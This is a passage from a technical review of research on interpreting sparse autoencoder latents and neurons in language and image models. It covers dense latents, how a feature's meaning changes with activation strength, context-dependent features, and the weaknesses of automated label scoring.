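Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B's published SAEs into classes, with an automatic test for each class. The classes differ mainly in whether they concern the input, a running quantity or the model's output, except for one class in the middle layers whose meaning depends on the surrounding text.

Some latents track position, meaning the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The researchers measured the model's activity along each latent's direction in 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and counted a latent as tracking position if its rank correlation with one of these distances was above 0.4 or below −0.4. A short label can name the distance, although a correlation of 0.4 leaves much of the latent's behaviour unexplained. The researchers used line breaks as a stand-in for paragraph boundaries, but at least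 one paragraph latent ignored line breaks they had inserted for formatting, so "position in the paragraph" describes it better than "distance from the last line break". An explainer that receives only 32-token excerpts, without their locations in the full text, would probably miss the latents that track position in the whole text.

**Output entropy.** At the end, a language model multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Some directions in the vector have almost no direct influence on these scores. In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten least influential directions. Three quarters of these were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of the layer's dense latents.

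Such directions can still affect the output indirectly. Before the final multiplication, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. When much of the vector lies in a direction with no direct influence on the scores, rescaling shrinks the rest, which moves the scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain. Sun and colleagues found an opposite pair of latents whose combined activation closely followed the prediction's entropy, the standard measure of this uncertainty. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when they held the rescaling factor fixed.

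"How uncertain the model is about the next token" is a good short label for this pair. But an explainer would be unlikely to find it, because the activating tokens show no clear pattern and the latents mostly promote meaningless tokens that were rare in the model's training data. Other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, and what they track is unknown.

**Initial letters.** Another class raises or lowers the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues listed the 100 tokens that each latent promotes most and the 100 that it suppresses most, and looked for lists where at least 90 tokens shared an initial. In the last layer, 114 latents had such a list, and 21 of them were dense, which is 20% of the layer's dense latents. One latent for R has a density of 0.16, and 98 of the 100 tokens on its list start with R. Sparser latents affect narrower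 sets of tokens, such as those that start with "br".

A sentence describes these latents very well if it states their output effect, such as "changes the probability that the next token starts with R". Such a sentence is much less useful for predicting when they are active. Far fewer than 16% of English words start with R, so the latent must often be active when no such word follows. An explainer would not get the label from the activating texts either, because the words that come before a word starting with R have nothing obvious in common.

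Some dense latents in early layers respond to nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which Sun and colleagues call "meaningful words". They compared activations with grammatical tags on about 200,000 tokens. For many of these latents, the grouping predicted activation with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, this AUC equals balanced accuracy. The label "meaningful words" is therefore about as good as the hypothetical label that removed a quarter of the reader's uncertainty. Narrower labels such as "verbs" did worse. In one pair from an early layer, one latent was active on meaning-heavy words and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in", so the boundary between them does not quite match the grammatical boundary between meaningful words and function words.

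Brian Chen and Josh Batson found similar features in a larger model. Their note "Interpretable dense features", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), covers the ten densest of 30 million features in a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activity. They had plausible readings for six, including content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end. The evidence is informal, since the readings were their best attempts and they did not score them. They suspected that all ten features had an interpretable role, because a dictionary with 30 million features has ample room to split dense features into sparser ones, yet these had stayed dense. They found no pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. Even the features for likely and unlikely sentence endings had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They saw no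 reason to expect such pairs in a transcoder, so the pairing may be specific to SAEs.

The first principal component is the direction along which a model's activity varies most. In Gemma 2 2B, two latents that point in opposite directions reconstruct most of this component. A sentence can define the pair geometrically, but a reader would learn nothing about the text from that definition. Sun and colleagues found no immediate interpretation of the pair.

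Later work suggests why there may be none. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the dominance of the first principal component to a few extremely large values, which models use to steer attention towards certain tokens. In the ten models they studied, this component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. An SAE can rebuild it from one well-aligned latent or from several partly aligned ones whose other components cancel out, and nothing in the type of SAE they mainly studied favours either option. Each training run therefore used a different set of 38 to 106 partly aligned latents. At most 2.6% of these had a match in another run, so a label for one of them would describe something that arose by chance in training. These latents need not be dense, since in Llama 3.1 8B they were active almost only on the first token of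 the text.

When Delisle and Tan removed the component before training the SAE, the labels of the most important latents often improved. In Pythia-1.4B, the labels' AUC rose from 0.55 to 0.73 with one model as explainer and another as scorer, and from 0.67 to 0.74 with the roles swapped. The scores fell in Gemma 2 2B, where the original problem was milder. The component accounted for only 78% of the variance there, and most of the important latents already had a match in other runs.

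Sun and colleagues report that they have explained less than half of the dense latents. Their classes also depend on thresholds that they chose partly for illustration, and some latents passed the tests for two classes. Short labels can, however, describe the latents for entropy and initial letters. Ordinary labels fail for these latents because the explainer is given only activating texts, which don't contain the evidence it needs.

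### Whether to remove dense latents

Other researchers have treated dense latents as a defect. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, changed the training of SAEs in 2025 to get rid of them. The usual penalty for their type of SAE is proportional to the average number of latents active at a token, which is the sum of all the densities. One latent with density 0.3 therefore costs as much as 30 latents with density 0.01. The team added a term that grows with the square of the density. In outline, the penalty becomes

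$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $p_0$ is the density at which the new term starts to dominate. If $p_0$ is 0.1, the dense latent now costs 1.2 units and the 30 sparse ones together cost 0.33, while under the old penalty both cost 0.3.

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at a given level of sparsity.

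To judge the effect on labels, they weighted each latent's score by its density. If an SAE has 990 latents with density 0.001 and a score of 0.9, and ten with density 0.3 and a score of 0.1, the plain average is 0.89. But an average token activates about one of the sparse latents and three of the dense ones, so the weighted average is only 0.30. A researcher who looks up the latents active on a particular sentence will mostly find bad labels. The new penalty made no clear difference to the plain average but tended to improve the weighted average, mainly in SAEs with many active latents per token.

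In every SAE whose scores the team broke down by density, denser latents scored lower. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. A scorer had to find the one excerpt out of five that did not belong to a latent, and almost none of the frequently active latents passed this test.

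Low scores are weak evidence that dense latents are artefacts, though. A latent that affects the next token's initial letter has a clear function but would also score badly on activating texts. Sun and colleagues regard their results as a challenge to efforts to remove dense latents. Rajamanoharan, who worked on the new penalty, also co-authored their paper.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense latents was a good idea. These latents might represent something meaningful that nobody has yet interpreted. The penalty might also just split an uninterpretable dense latent into several sparser, equally uninterpretable ones. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the team's account of the experiment, objected that if the model does have dense directions, splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's own features, even if the labels scored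 better. Label scores can't resolve this because they measure how well a description fits a latent, not whether the latent is a good unit. Steering might help, but the team had not yet tested the new SAEs that way.

The answer may also differ between latents. Sun and colleagues think some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features. Splitting these latents would be an improvement, and the parts might have good short labels. Smith and colleagues suggest that a penalty might need to target only the pathological latents, but Sun and colleagues say that distinguishing noisy sums from true dense features is an open challenge.

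## Features whose meaning changes with activation strength

Most labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but most of its activations are much weaker. Strength and meaning can be related in three ways. A graded feature tracks one concept and activates more strongly the more that concept is present. A feature with a noisy lower range tracks one concept when it is strongly active and nothing in particular when it is weakly active. A mixed feature tracks different concepts at different activation strengths.

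Suppose the strongest examples of a feature all involve snow and skiing, so an explainer labels it "snow and skiing". A reader then finds the feature active at a third of its maximum strength. If the feature is graded, the input probably relates to winter, such as a frosty road. If its lower range is noise, the input could be anything. If the feature is mixed, the input may reliably contain something else, such as a dog. The reader can't tell from the label which of these to expect, because it would be the same in all three cases.

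*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in the image network ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another neuron in the same layer responds to birds over most of its activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

The usual scores rarely expose the problem. Detection and fuzzing ignore activation strength. Simulation accounts for it, but a few very large values can dominate its correlation score, so a label can score well while being wrong about most weak activations. How much this matters depends on what triggers the weak activations and whether the model uses them.

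### SAE latents from weak to strong

Researchers at Anthropic examined both questions in 2023 with an SAE latent for Arabic script in a very small language model. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5 and 25% where the latent was barely active. Even 25% is almost 200 times the base rate, so the weak activations were not pure noise. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text over the whole range of activation strengths, and the effect was larger at higher activations.

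In 2024 the team studied latents in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest activations of one latent were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The team suggested several possible explanations. The activation might represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. But the SAE might also have separated the features badly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low activations. Only the first two explanations would make the latent graded. The team chose its examples for being easy to interpret, so those examples can't show how common graded latents are.

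*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) introduces a more general test that needs no labels. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 and divided each latent's activations into deciles by strength. A scorer model received five short texts that all activated the same latent, four from one decile and one from another, and had to find the odd one out, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

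The scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, found a text from the weakest decile among four from the strongest 51% of the time. It found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, and when the four texts came from a low decile, it essentially never did better than chance (20%). If latents were simply on or off and had one meaning each, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20% throughout. The results don't fit graded latents either, because neighbouring deciles would then be hard to tell apart and distant ones easier, and a weak example among strong ones would be about as easy to spot as a strong example among weak ones.

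Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents are not on-off features with a single meaning, and they see no clear evidence of perfectly graded ones. Noise in the lower activation range would produce this asymmetry. Four strong examples share a theme, so a weak one stands out, but four weak examples have too little in common for a strong one to stand out. The scorer may even have mistaken the strong example for the most typical of the five, which would explain a result below chance. But a lower range containing several unrelated concepts would produce much the same result, and averages over many latents could hide some graded ones.

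In a simpler version of the test, the odd one out was a text that did not activate the latent at all. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy was above 75% even in the low deciles, so the weak activations of these latents must have something recognisable in common.

### Whether weak activations matter

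The Anthropic researchers were not very worried about weak activations because the strongest ones affect the model most. This is true for any single token, since the decoder multiplies a latent's direction by its activation. But weak activations can be so much more common that they add up to more. If a latent has ten activations of 8 and 200 activations of 1, the strong ones total 80 and the weak ones total 200.

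Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50 comes from the images that activate it most strongly. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and prediction error changed on each image in a large collection. On average, the 0.2% of images that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Images in the top 0.2% had about eight times the average effect, but a label based only on them would cover almost none of what the neuron does.

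These figures measure influence rather than meaning. The researchers added up the sizes of the changes whether they made predictions better or worse, so a random disturbance at low values would count too. An SAE latent is inactive on most tokens, unlike a typical neuron in an image network, so its strongest activations may account for a larger share of its effect. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) likewise concludes from masking experiments that image networks use all of a neuron's activations, but it considers those with only generic labels, such as "Sky OR Blue", less important than the rest.

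### Activation ranges for separate concepts

Some researchers think that many neurons respond to several concepts, each in its own range of activation values. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They used texts that people had sorted into classes, including four kinds of news, six emotions and 14 categories of encyclopedia article. For each text, they recorded the activation of every neuron in a late layer, then compared activations across classes.

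Within one class, a neuron's values roughly followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Different classes often had different means. The researchers' method, NeuronLens, therefore assigns each class $c$ a range of values for neuron $j$ in layer $l$:

$$AR(l,j,c) = [\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma].$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on texts of that class, and $\tau$ sets the width of the range.

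Suppose a neuron has a mean of 1.0 on technology news and 2.2 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. With $\tau = 1.5$, the ranges are 0.55 to 1.45 and 1.75 to 2.65. They don't overlap, but each leaves out about 13% of its class. With $\tau = 2.5$, the value Haider and colleagues used, each range covers almost 99% of its class, but the ranges are 0.25 to 1.75 and 1.45 to 2.95, so a value of 1.6 belongs to both. With equal standard deviations, two ranges are separate only if the means are more than $2\tau\sigma$ apart, which is 1.5 when $\tau = 2.5$.

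Real classes often overlap much more than this. The paper's abstract describes the overlap as minimal, but in its results for Llama, only 4% to 27% of comparisons between two classes had an overlap below 25%, depending on the collection, and 24% to 42% had an overlap above 75%. The classes overlapped much less in versions of BERT trained for these tasks.

The researchers then tried to erase one class at a time from a model's abilities. They picked the neurons with the largest average values for that class, ignoring the sign. They set these neurons to zero either on every text or only when a neuron's value fell within the range for the class. Both methods erased the target class about equally well, but the range method usually damaged the other classes less.

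For Llama on the 14 categories, setting whole neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the other classes by 91 percentage points, and the range method lowered it by 66. This 25-point difference was the largest, but a 66-point loss means the range method still did not remove one concept precisely. In GPT-2 the losses were 15 points and 1.5 points, a difference of about 14. (The paper's introduction attributes the 14-point difference to Llama, but its results show it for GPT-2.) The range method also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.0 to 7.9 instead of 12.2.

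### Separate concepts or one scale

The erasure experiments show that the classes have different distributions, but not that each range has its own meaning. The range method changes only some of the values that the cruder method changes, so it affects other classes less whenever some of their values lie outside the target's range. In the technology and business news example, setting values between 0.25 and 1.75 to zero affects almost 99% of the technology texts but only about 7% of the business texts.

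A graded neuron could produce these same results. Suppose a neuron activates more strongly the more commercial a text is. Technology news is somewhat commercial and business news is very commercial, so the activations for each class would form a bell curve around a different mean. Erasing the lower range of activations would hurt performance on technology news but have little effect on business news. Yet the neuron would have one meaning over its whole range, and the label "how commercial the text is" would describe it better than separate labels for technology and business news.

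Haider and colleagues also looked at sample texts from different parts of a range. For one neuron, texts near the middle of the technology range were about microchips, while texts near the upper edge were about topics like subscription prices for wireless internet. The researchers see this as a transition from technology to business, but it also fits a scale of how commercial a text is. The interpretations came from a language model that was given the texts' position in the range and had to choose from the names of the existing classes, so it could not have proposed a scale.

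Another problem is the small number of classes. A collection with four kinds of news contains no recipes, poems or computer code, any of which might also produce values around 2.2. "Business news, from 1.45 to 2.95" may therefore have good recall but very poor precision on ordinary text. The researchers also repeated the erasure with narrower concepts. Erasing question marks from Llama reduced accuracy on full stops and exclamation marks by 23 points with whole neurons and 9 points with ranges. It is harder to think of a scale that would order these marks, but the range method would still do less damage whenever the distributions differ. The same objection applies to a preliminary experiment on SAE latents, from which the researchers conclude that latents are not strictly limited to one meaning.

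A better test would use texts that change in small steps, for example from a neutral product description to an advertisement. A graded neuron's activation should rise with each step. There is no reason to expect this of a mixed neuron, because its concepts need not lie on a common scale.

### One formula for each range

An earlier method from image recognition did not depend on a few classes. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used a clustering algorithm to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts, joined by words such as OR and AND NOT, that best matched the image regions where the activation fell in that range.

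They found examples of all three relations between strength and meaning. One neuron in the network ResNet-18 responded to streets, in more and more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The lowest ranges often had formulas like "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few formulas came up for many neurons. To find out why, the researchers applied their method to untrained networks and got formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that the method produces such formulas when activations are random. In the trained network, 93% of neurons had one in the lowest range and 37% in the next, but almost none had one in the upper three. Applying the method to an untrained network is a useful way to check whether a lower range is noise, because even random activations will get some label.

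The researchers also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the whole range. Earlier work by others had found 31% when looking only at the highest activations. The comparison suggests that labels based on the top range hide a great deal, but the two figures use different standards. A neuron passed the new test only if the concepts in all five ranges were related. If each range had an independent 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the share of neurons that failed would be

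$$1-(1-0.31)^5 \approx 84\%.$$

Five chances to fail could therefore account for the whole increase, even if the lower ranges were no more mixed than the top one. This comparison is rough, because the ranges of one neuron are not independent. The judgements were also subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge. The formulas fitted loosely too, and two formulas can look unrelated because both are poor descriptions. In the highest range, the regions matching the formula and the regions activating the neuron shared an average of only 9% of their combined area.

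A feature can also look more mixed than it is when the image collection has too few examples of its concept. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, it can fill the top 0.1% of a neuron's activations, but at least 450 of the 500 images in the top 1% must show something else, even if the neuron detects the concept perfectly. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced an automatic labelling method, found that its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but that images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts. The paper suggests that the shortage of examples was partly responsible, and notes that labels for common properties such as colours fitted these wider samples better.

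### Labels written from weaker activations

An explainer could be given texts that activate the feature less strongly. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tried this on 60 neurons of GPT-2 XL in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Their method, PRISM, writes five labels for each feature, normally from texts in the top 1% of activations, but here they used texts from each quarter of the activation range in turn. To score a label, they had a language model write ten texts about it and compared the neuron's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The score, an AUC, is the probability that a text written from the label activates the neuron more than a random text does.

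The best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average when the texts came from the top quarter, as good as the usual method. The scores for the second, third and bottom quarters were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.69. Even these scores may overstate the labels' quality, because the best of five labels borrowed from other neurons scored 0.65.

Kopf and colleagues conclude that description quality increases with activation strength. But their score is high only when texts written from a label activate the neuron strongly, so even a good label for a low range scores badly. Suppose a label correctly describes the texts in the bottom quarter. New texts written from it should also fall in the bottom quarter, where on average they would activate the neuron more strongly than only about an eighth of random texts do. A perfect label would therefore score about 0.125, far below the chance level of 0.5. The results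 show that labels from weaker examples are poor guides to what activates a neuron strongly, but not whether the lower ranges contain noise, other concepts or weaker forms of the main one.

The average over all five labels is more informative about the bottom quarter. It was 0.53, so texts written from these labels activated the neurons about as much as random texts did. The labels evidently did not capture what the texts in the bottom quarter had in common, if anything.

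### Negative values

Some neurons can take large negative values as well as large positive ones. In GPT-2's feed-forward layers, a neuron's value can't fall below about −0.17, but Llama and many other recent models multiply two numbers to get each neuron's value, so it can be strongly negative. The value then multiplies a fixed output direction, so a negative value has the opposite direct effect to a positive one, making tokens that the neuron would otherwise promote less likely. Kopf and colleagues label only positive activations, even in Llama, so their descriptions leave out what these neurons do when their values are negative.

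There is evidence that negative activations have patterns of their own. La Rosa and colleagues compared ResNet-18, where the activations they studied can't be negative, with a layer of DenseNet-161, where they can. In the DenseNet-161 layer, formulas typical of random activations appeared in 95% of neurons in the middle range, which contained the values near zero, but in only 5% at either end. Haider and colleagues rank neurons by the absolute size of their values for the same reason, and their formula works unchanged for negative values. For example, a class with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets the range from −2.25 to −0.75.

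A single label such as "from past to future" can cover both positive and negative activations if they are opposite ends of one scale, as with many opposite pairs of SAE latents. But activations with opposite effects on the output don't necessarily have opposite causes. The texts that make a neuron strongly negative may be unrelated to those that make it strongly positive, and then the neuron needs two labels. Cammarata's estimate for neuron poles treats the two signs as separate units.

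### Descriptions that include strength

A description could account for activation strength by having one entry for each range. Each entry would give the limits of the range, what the inputs in it have in common and what share of the activations it covers. An explainer should also be able to enter "no pattern found", so that it doesn't have to invent a concept for noise. For example, the entries for the ResNet-50 neuron might be "snow and skiing, above 60% of the maximum", "dog-like animals, from 20% to 60%" and "no pattern found, below 20%", though these limits are made up. A graded feature would need only one entry describing how its inputs change with activation, such as "streets, in more specific settings as activation rises".

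The number of entries should depend on the feature. La Rosa and colleagues always use five ranges with three concepts each, and Oikarinen and Weng object that 15 concepts per neuron are hard to understand. They instead describe each neuron with a weighted sum of at most ten concepts. The description of the snow and dog neuron begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled", and concepts that activate the neuron less get smaller weights. The sum predicts the neuron's activation for every image without dividing the activations into ranges. On ResNet-50, the better of two versions reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method, which gave each neuron one label.

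These descriptions are still far from complete. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the neurons' real values with the predicted ones, the descriptions scored only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means the network's performance is unchanged and 0 means it is no better than with each neuron fixed at its average value.

Descriptions with several ranges also need to be scored differently. A test like the one Kopf and colleagues used would have to check whether texts written from an entry activate the feature within the stated range, rather than as strongly as possible. If the entry for the middle range is "dogs", new texts about dogs should produce middling values, and a very high value would count as an error.

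## Features whose meaning depends on the surrounding text

A feature can depend on the surrounding text in two quite different ways. Some features have a fixed trigger that counts only under a certain condition. Suppose a feature is active on the word "party", but only in texts about politics. Whether it is active at a token $t$ in a text $c$ then follows the rule

$$a(t,c) > 0 \iff t\in T \ \text{ and }\ c\in C,$$

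where $T$ contains only the word "party" and $C$ contains all political texts. Both sets stay the same from one text to the next, so the label "'party' in political texts" is complete. The neuron for "stop" after "don't" or "can't" works this way too. Sometimes the condition is all there is. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, mention a latent in Gemma 2 9B that is active on any token that follows a punctuation mark. Conditions like these add a few words to a label, and semantic regexes, a formal notation for describing features, have a modifier for them.

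Other features may stand for different things in different documents. Such a feature might be active on everything about the home team in a match report and on everything about the sauce in a recipe. The rule is then

$$a(t,c) > 0 \iff t \text{ is about } k(c),$$

where $k(c)$ is the topic that the feature stands for in text $c$. No fixed label can name this topic, because it changes. A label can still state what determines the topic, if that is simple enough. "The person named first in the text" is a fixed label that picks out a different person each time, much as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking. But if $k$ follows no rule that a reader could apply, a label cannot tell the reader where to expect activations.

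### Latents that follow the current topic

The best candidates for this second kind are some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues found in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, which stay active over long stretches of text. If a latent with density 0.3 activated independently on each token, its runs would average 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 tokens, so an average run of 14 tokens would be ten times as long as expected. The latents come in opposite pairs, and the active one often changes when the topic changes.

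Sun and colleagues call some latents context-binding because these latents appear to bind to the main ideas of whatever text the model is reading. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, while its partner, latent 2009, was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, 7541 was active on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. The direction of such a latent might serve as a register, where the model tracks which concept is currently active.

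Latent 7541 shows why such features are hard to label. A language model wrote explanations for it from sets of five examples. When all five examples came from the same text, the model produced explanations such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series". When they came from different texts, it produced phrases like "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts", which could apply to almost anything. This contrast alone is weak evidence that the latent's meaning depends on the surrounding text, because examples from one text usually share a topic, and the model may describe that topic whatever the latent represents.

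Sun and colleagues therefore tested the pairs by steering. They had Gemma 2 2B continue texts of at least 400 tokens, and for each text they collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which one of the two latents had been active. The model wrote one continuation without steering and one steered towards each latent. To steer, the researchers removed the pair's direction from the model's activity, then added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases or the second's, or marked it as unclear.

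A normal continuation may already favour one of the topics, so the researchers counted only the cases in which steering changed the verdict, called flips. If steering had no consistent effect, about half of the flips would go in the intended direction. The researchers classed latents as context-binding if more than 75% did. They plotted only pairs with at least 40 flips, and 30 or more out of 40 would go in the intended direction by chance in only about one pair in 900. One pair in layer 13 reached 81.5%. Its first latent had tracked children's mental health in one text and promotions at Dave & Buster's, a chain of restaurants and arcades, in another.

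The judge also compared the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 pairs that did best in the steering test, the verdict was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the phrases came from the same text and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. For the pair of latents 7541 and 2009, the rates were 4% and 71%, respectively.

A latent with one concrete meaning would not behave like this. If latent 7541 stood for casinos everywhere, its phrases from other texts would also be about casinos, and the judge would have little trouble recognising the topic. But the test itself produces part of the gap. The continuation of a text about a casino sale will tend to resemble phrases from that text whichever direction the researchers steer, which keeps the rate of unclear verdicts low. Repeating the comparison with random directions would show how much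 of the gap comes from this resemblance.

### Changing topics or one abstract property

The results could also mean that each latent represents a single property that is the same in every text but too abstract to put into words easily. Sun and colleagues say this is difficult to rule out, but they lean towards binding because the steered continuations brought up such specific ideas from the text. This argument isn't decisive, because the model can draw on the whole text when it writes, so steering it towards an abstract property would also produce specific ideas. For example, if steering made the model more likely to write about events than background, a text about a casino sale might well continue with the search for a buyer.

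The examples for latents 7541 and 2009 suggest a property of this sort. The search for a buyer and the press conference are both events, while casino facts and healthcare are both subject matter. With only two texts, this could easily be a coincidence. For another pair of latents in layer 12, no such property is obvious. One was active on descriptions of a game in one text and on sunrise in another. The other was active on the teams and who won or lost in the first text, and on years or locations in the second.

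A guessing test could distinguish between the two readings. A reader would study several texts with the activations of both latents marked, then receive a new text and its two main topics, and guess which topic belongs to which latent. If the latents represent a general property, a good reader should learn to guess right more than half the time, even without naming the property. If the model assigns topics to latents arbitrarily in each text, studying other texts won't improve the reader's guesses.

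In the arbitrary case, the best possible label would be something like "one of the text's two main topics". The reader would still have one bit of uncertainty per text about which topic it is. A reader who guesses wrong will be wrong about nearly every activation in that text, so over many texts the label's balanced accuracy would be about 0.5, no better than having no label. A single marked phrase from the text would show which topic it is, and the label would then predict the remaining activations well. Detection and simulation don't include such a phrase, so this label would score very poorly on both even though it described the latent's role correctly.

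### Features that carry out an operation

A feature's effect can also change with the text. Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like features, which are tied to a fixed piece of information such as Paris, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the text supplies. In one of their tasks, a random sequence repeats and the model has to copy the word that followed it earlier. A feature that supports this copying should make "apple" more likely in one text and "car" in another.

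To measure this, the researchers removed the same latent $j$ from the model's activity in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\big(D(z^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)}e_j)\big) - \phi^{(c)}\big(D(z^{(c)})\big).$$

Here $z^{(c)}$ contains the latents' activations in context $c$, $e_j$ selects latent $j$, $D$ is the SAE's decoder, and $\phi^{(c)}$ stands for the rest of the model, which turns the decoded activity into scores. Removing a latent always changes the decoded activity along the same direction, but later layers can turn that change into different effects. The researchers compared the effects by their average cosine similarity,

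$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos\big(\Delta_j^{(c_i)},\Delta_j^{(c_k)}\big).$$

If removing a latent lowers only the score of "apple" in one context and only the score of "car" in another, the similarity between the two effects is 0. If it lowers only the score of "apple" in both contexts, the similarity is 1.

Researchers selected pointer-like features from Gemma 2 2B using four tasks: copying, finding the label for a set of trigger words, completing rules about invented categories, and translating words. For each task, they kept the features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of 50,000 examples and checked that this held across different prompts. Removing nine of these features in one SAE reduced accuracy on the trigger-word task from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

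Only three of the 239 pointer-like features had effects that pointed in one consistent direction. This total counts a latent once for each combination of task and SAE in which it appeared. Three more had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. Value-like features, which the researchers chose for their role in recalling a city's country, were more orderly. Of the 10,632 with enough data, about 19% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 had a single consistent direction.

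A single steering direction is thus a poor summary of most of these features, but a sentence might still be a good one. The label "Copies the word that followed this sequence earlier" stays the same in every context, and a reader with the text could use it to work out which word the feature promotes. A copying feature would be expected to have diffuse effects, but so would a feature with unrelated side effects in every context. Supporting the label would require showing that removing the feature specifically lowers the score of the copied word. The findings also come from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts for each feature.

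Even a feature that is easy to recognise in text can have an unexpected effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examined features whose strongest contexts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering these features made Qwen3-1.7B switch to a contemplative voice and made Gemma 2 2B switch to a collective "we". The label described when the features were active but not all of their effects.

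### Features that only seem to depend on context

Labels can also be wrong in the opposite way, when they describe a feature as responding to a whole passage but a few words are enough to activate it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma et al., 2026) examines latents that appear to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing activations on texts in which a model works through a problem with activations on ordinary text, then keeping the latents that differ most. But reasoning texts also share a vocabulary, so a latent that is active on words like "therefore" and "wait" would pass this selection without representing reasoning.

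Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens associated with each candidate feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each of 22 set-ups, which used different models, layers and collections of reasoning texts.

For the remaining candidates, a language model produced two kinds of counterexamples: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of the most strongly activating reasoning texts that kept the meaning but did not activate it. The paraphrases are stronger evidence that a feature does not represent reasoning. A reasoning feature might respond to an inserted "therefore", since the word is some evidence of reasoning, but it should not stop activating when the same reasoning is put in other words. In a small steering experiment, changing the features had little effect on benchmark results.

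The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Reasoning varies greatly from one problem to the next, while the wording that accompanies it is stable, and a sparsity constraint favours the stable part. This shows only that this method of selecting features tends to find something other than reasoning; models may still represent reasoning internally. A list of cue words would therefore often be a more accurate label than "reasoning", without being longer.

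The same kind of experiment can distinguish all the cases in this section. If "party" activates a feature in a political speech, a researcher can put the word in a recipe, then replace it in the speech with another word. A feature with an unconditional trigger stays active in the recipe, while one with a conditional trigger doesn't. A feature bound to the topic of the speech stays active in the speech when "party" is replaced, as long as the new word is still about that topic.

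### Text written for each occurrence

If a feature's meaning changes from text to text, researchers can drop the permanent label and instead describe the model's activity separately at each token. Several groups have trained language models to do this. *LatentQA*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody knows everything that an activation represents, so the researchers generated a set of activations with matching questions and answers.

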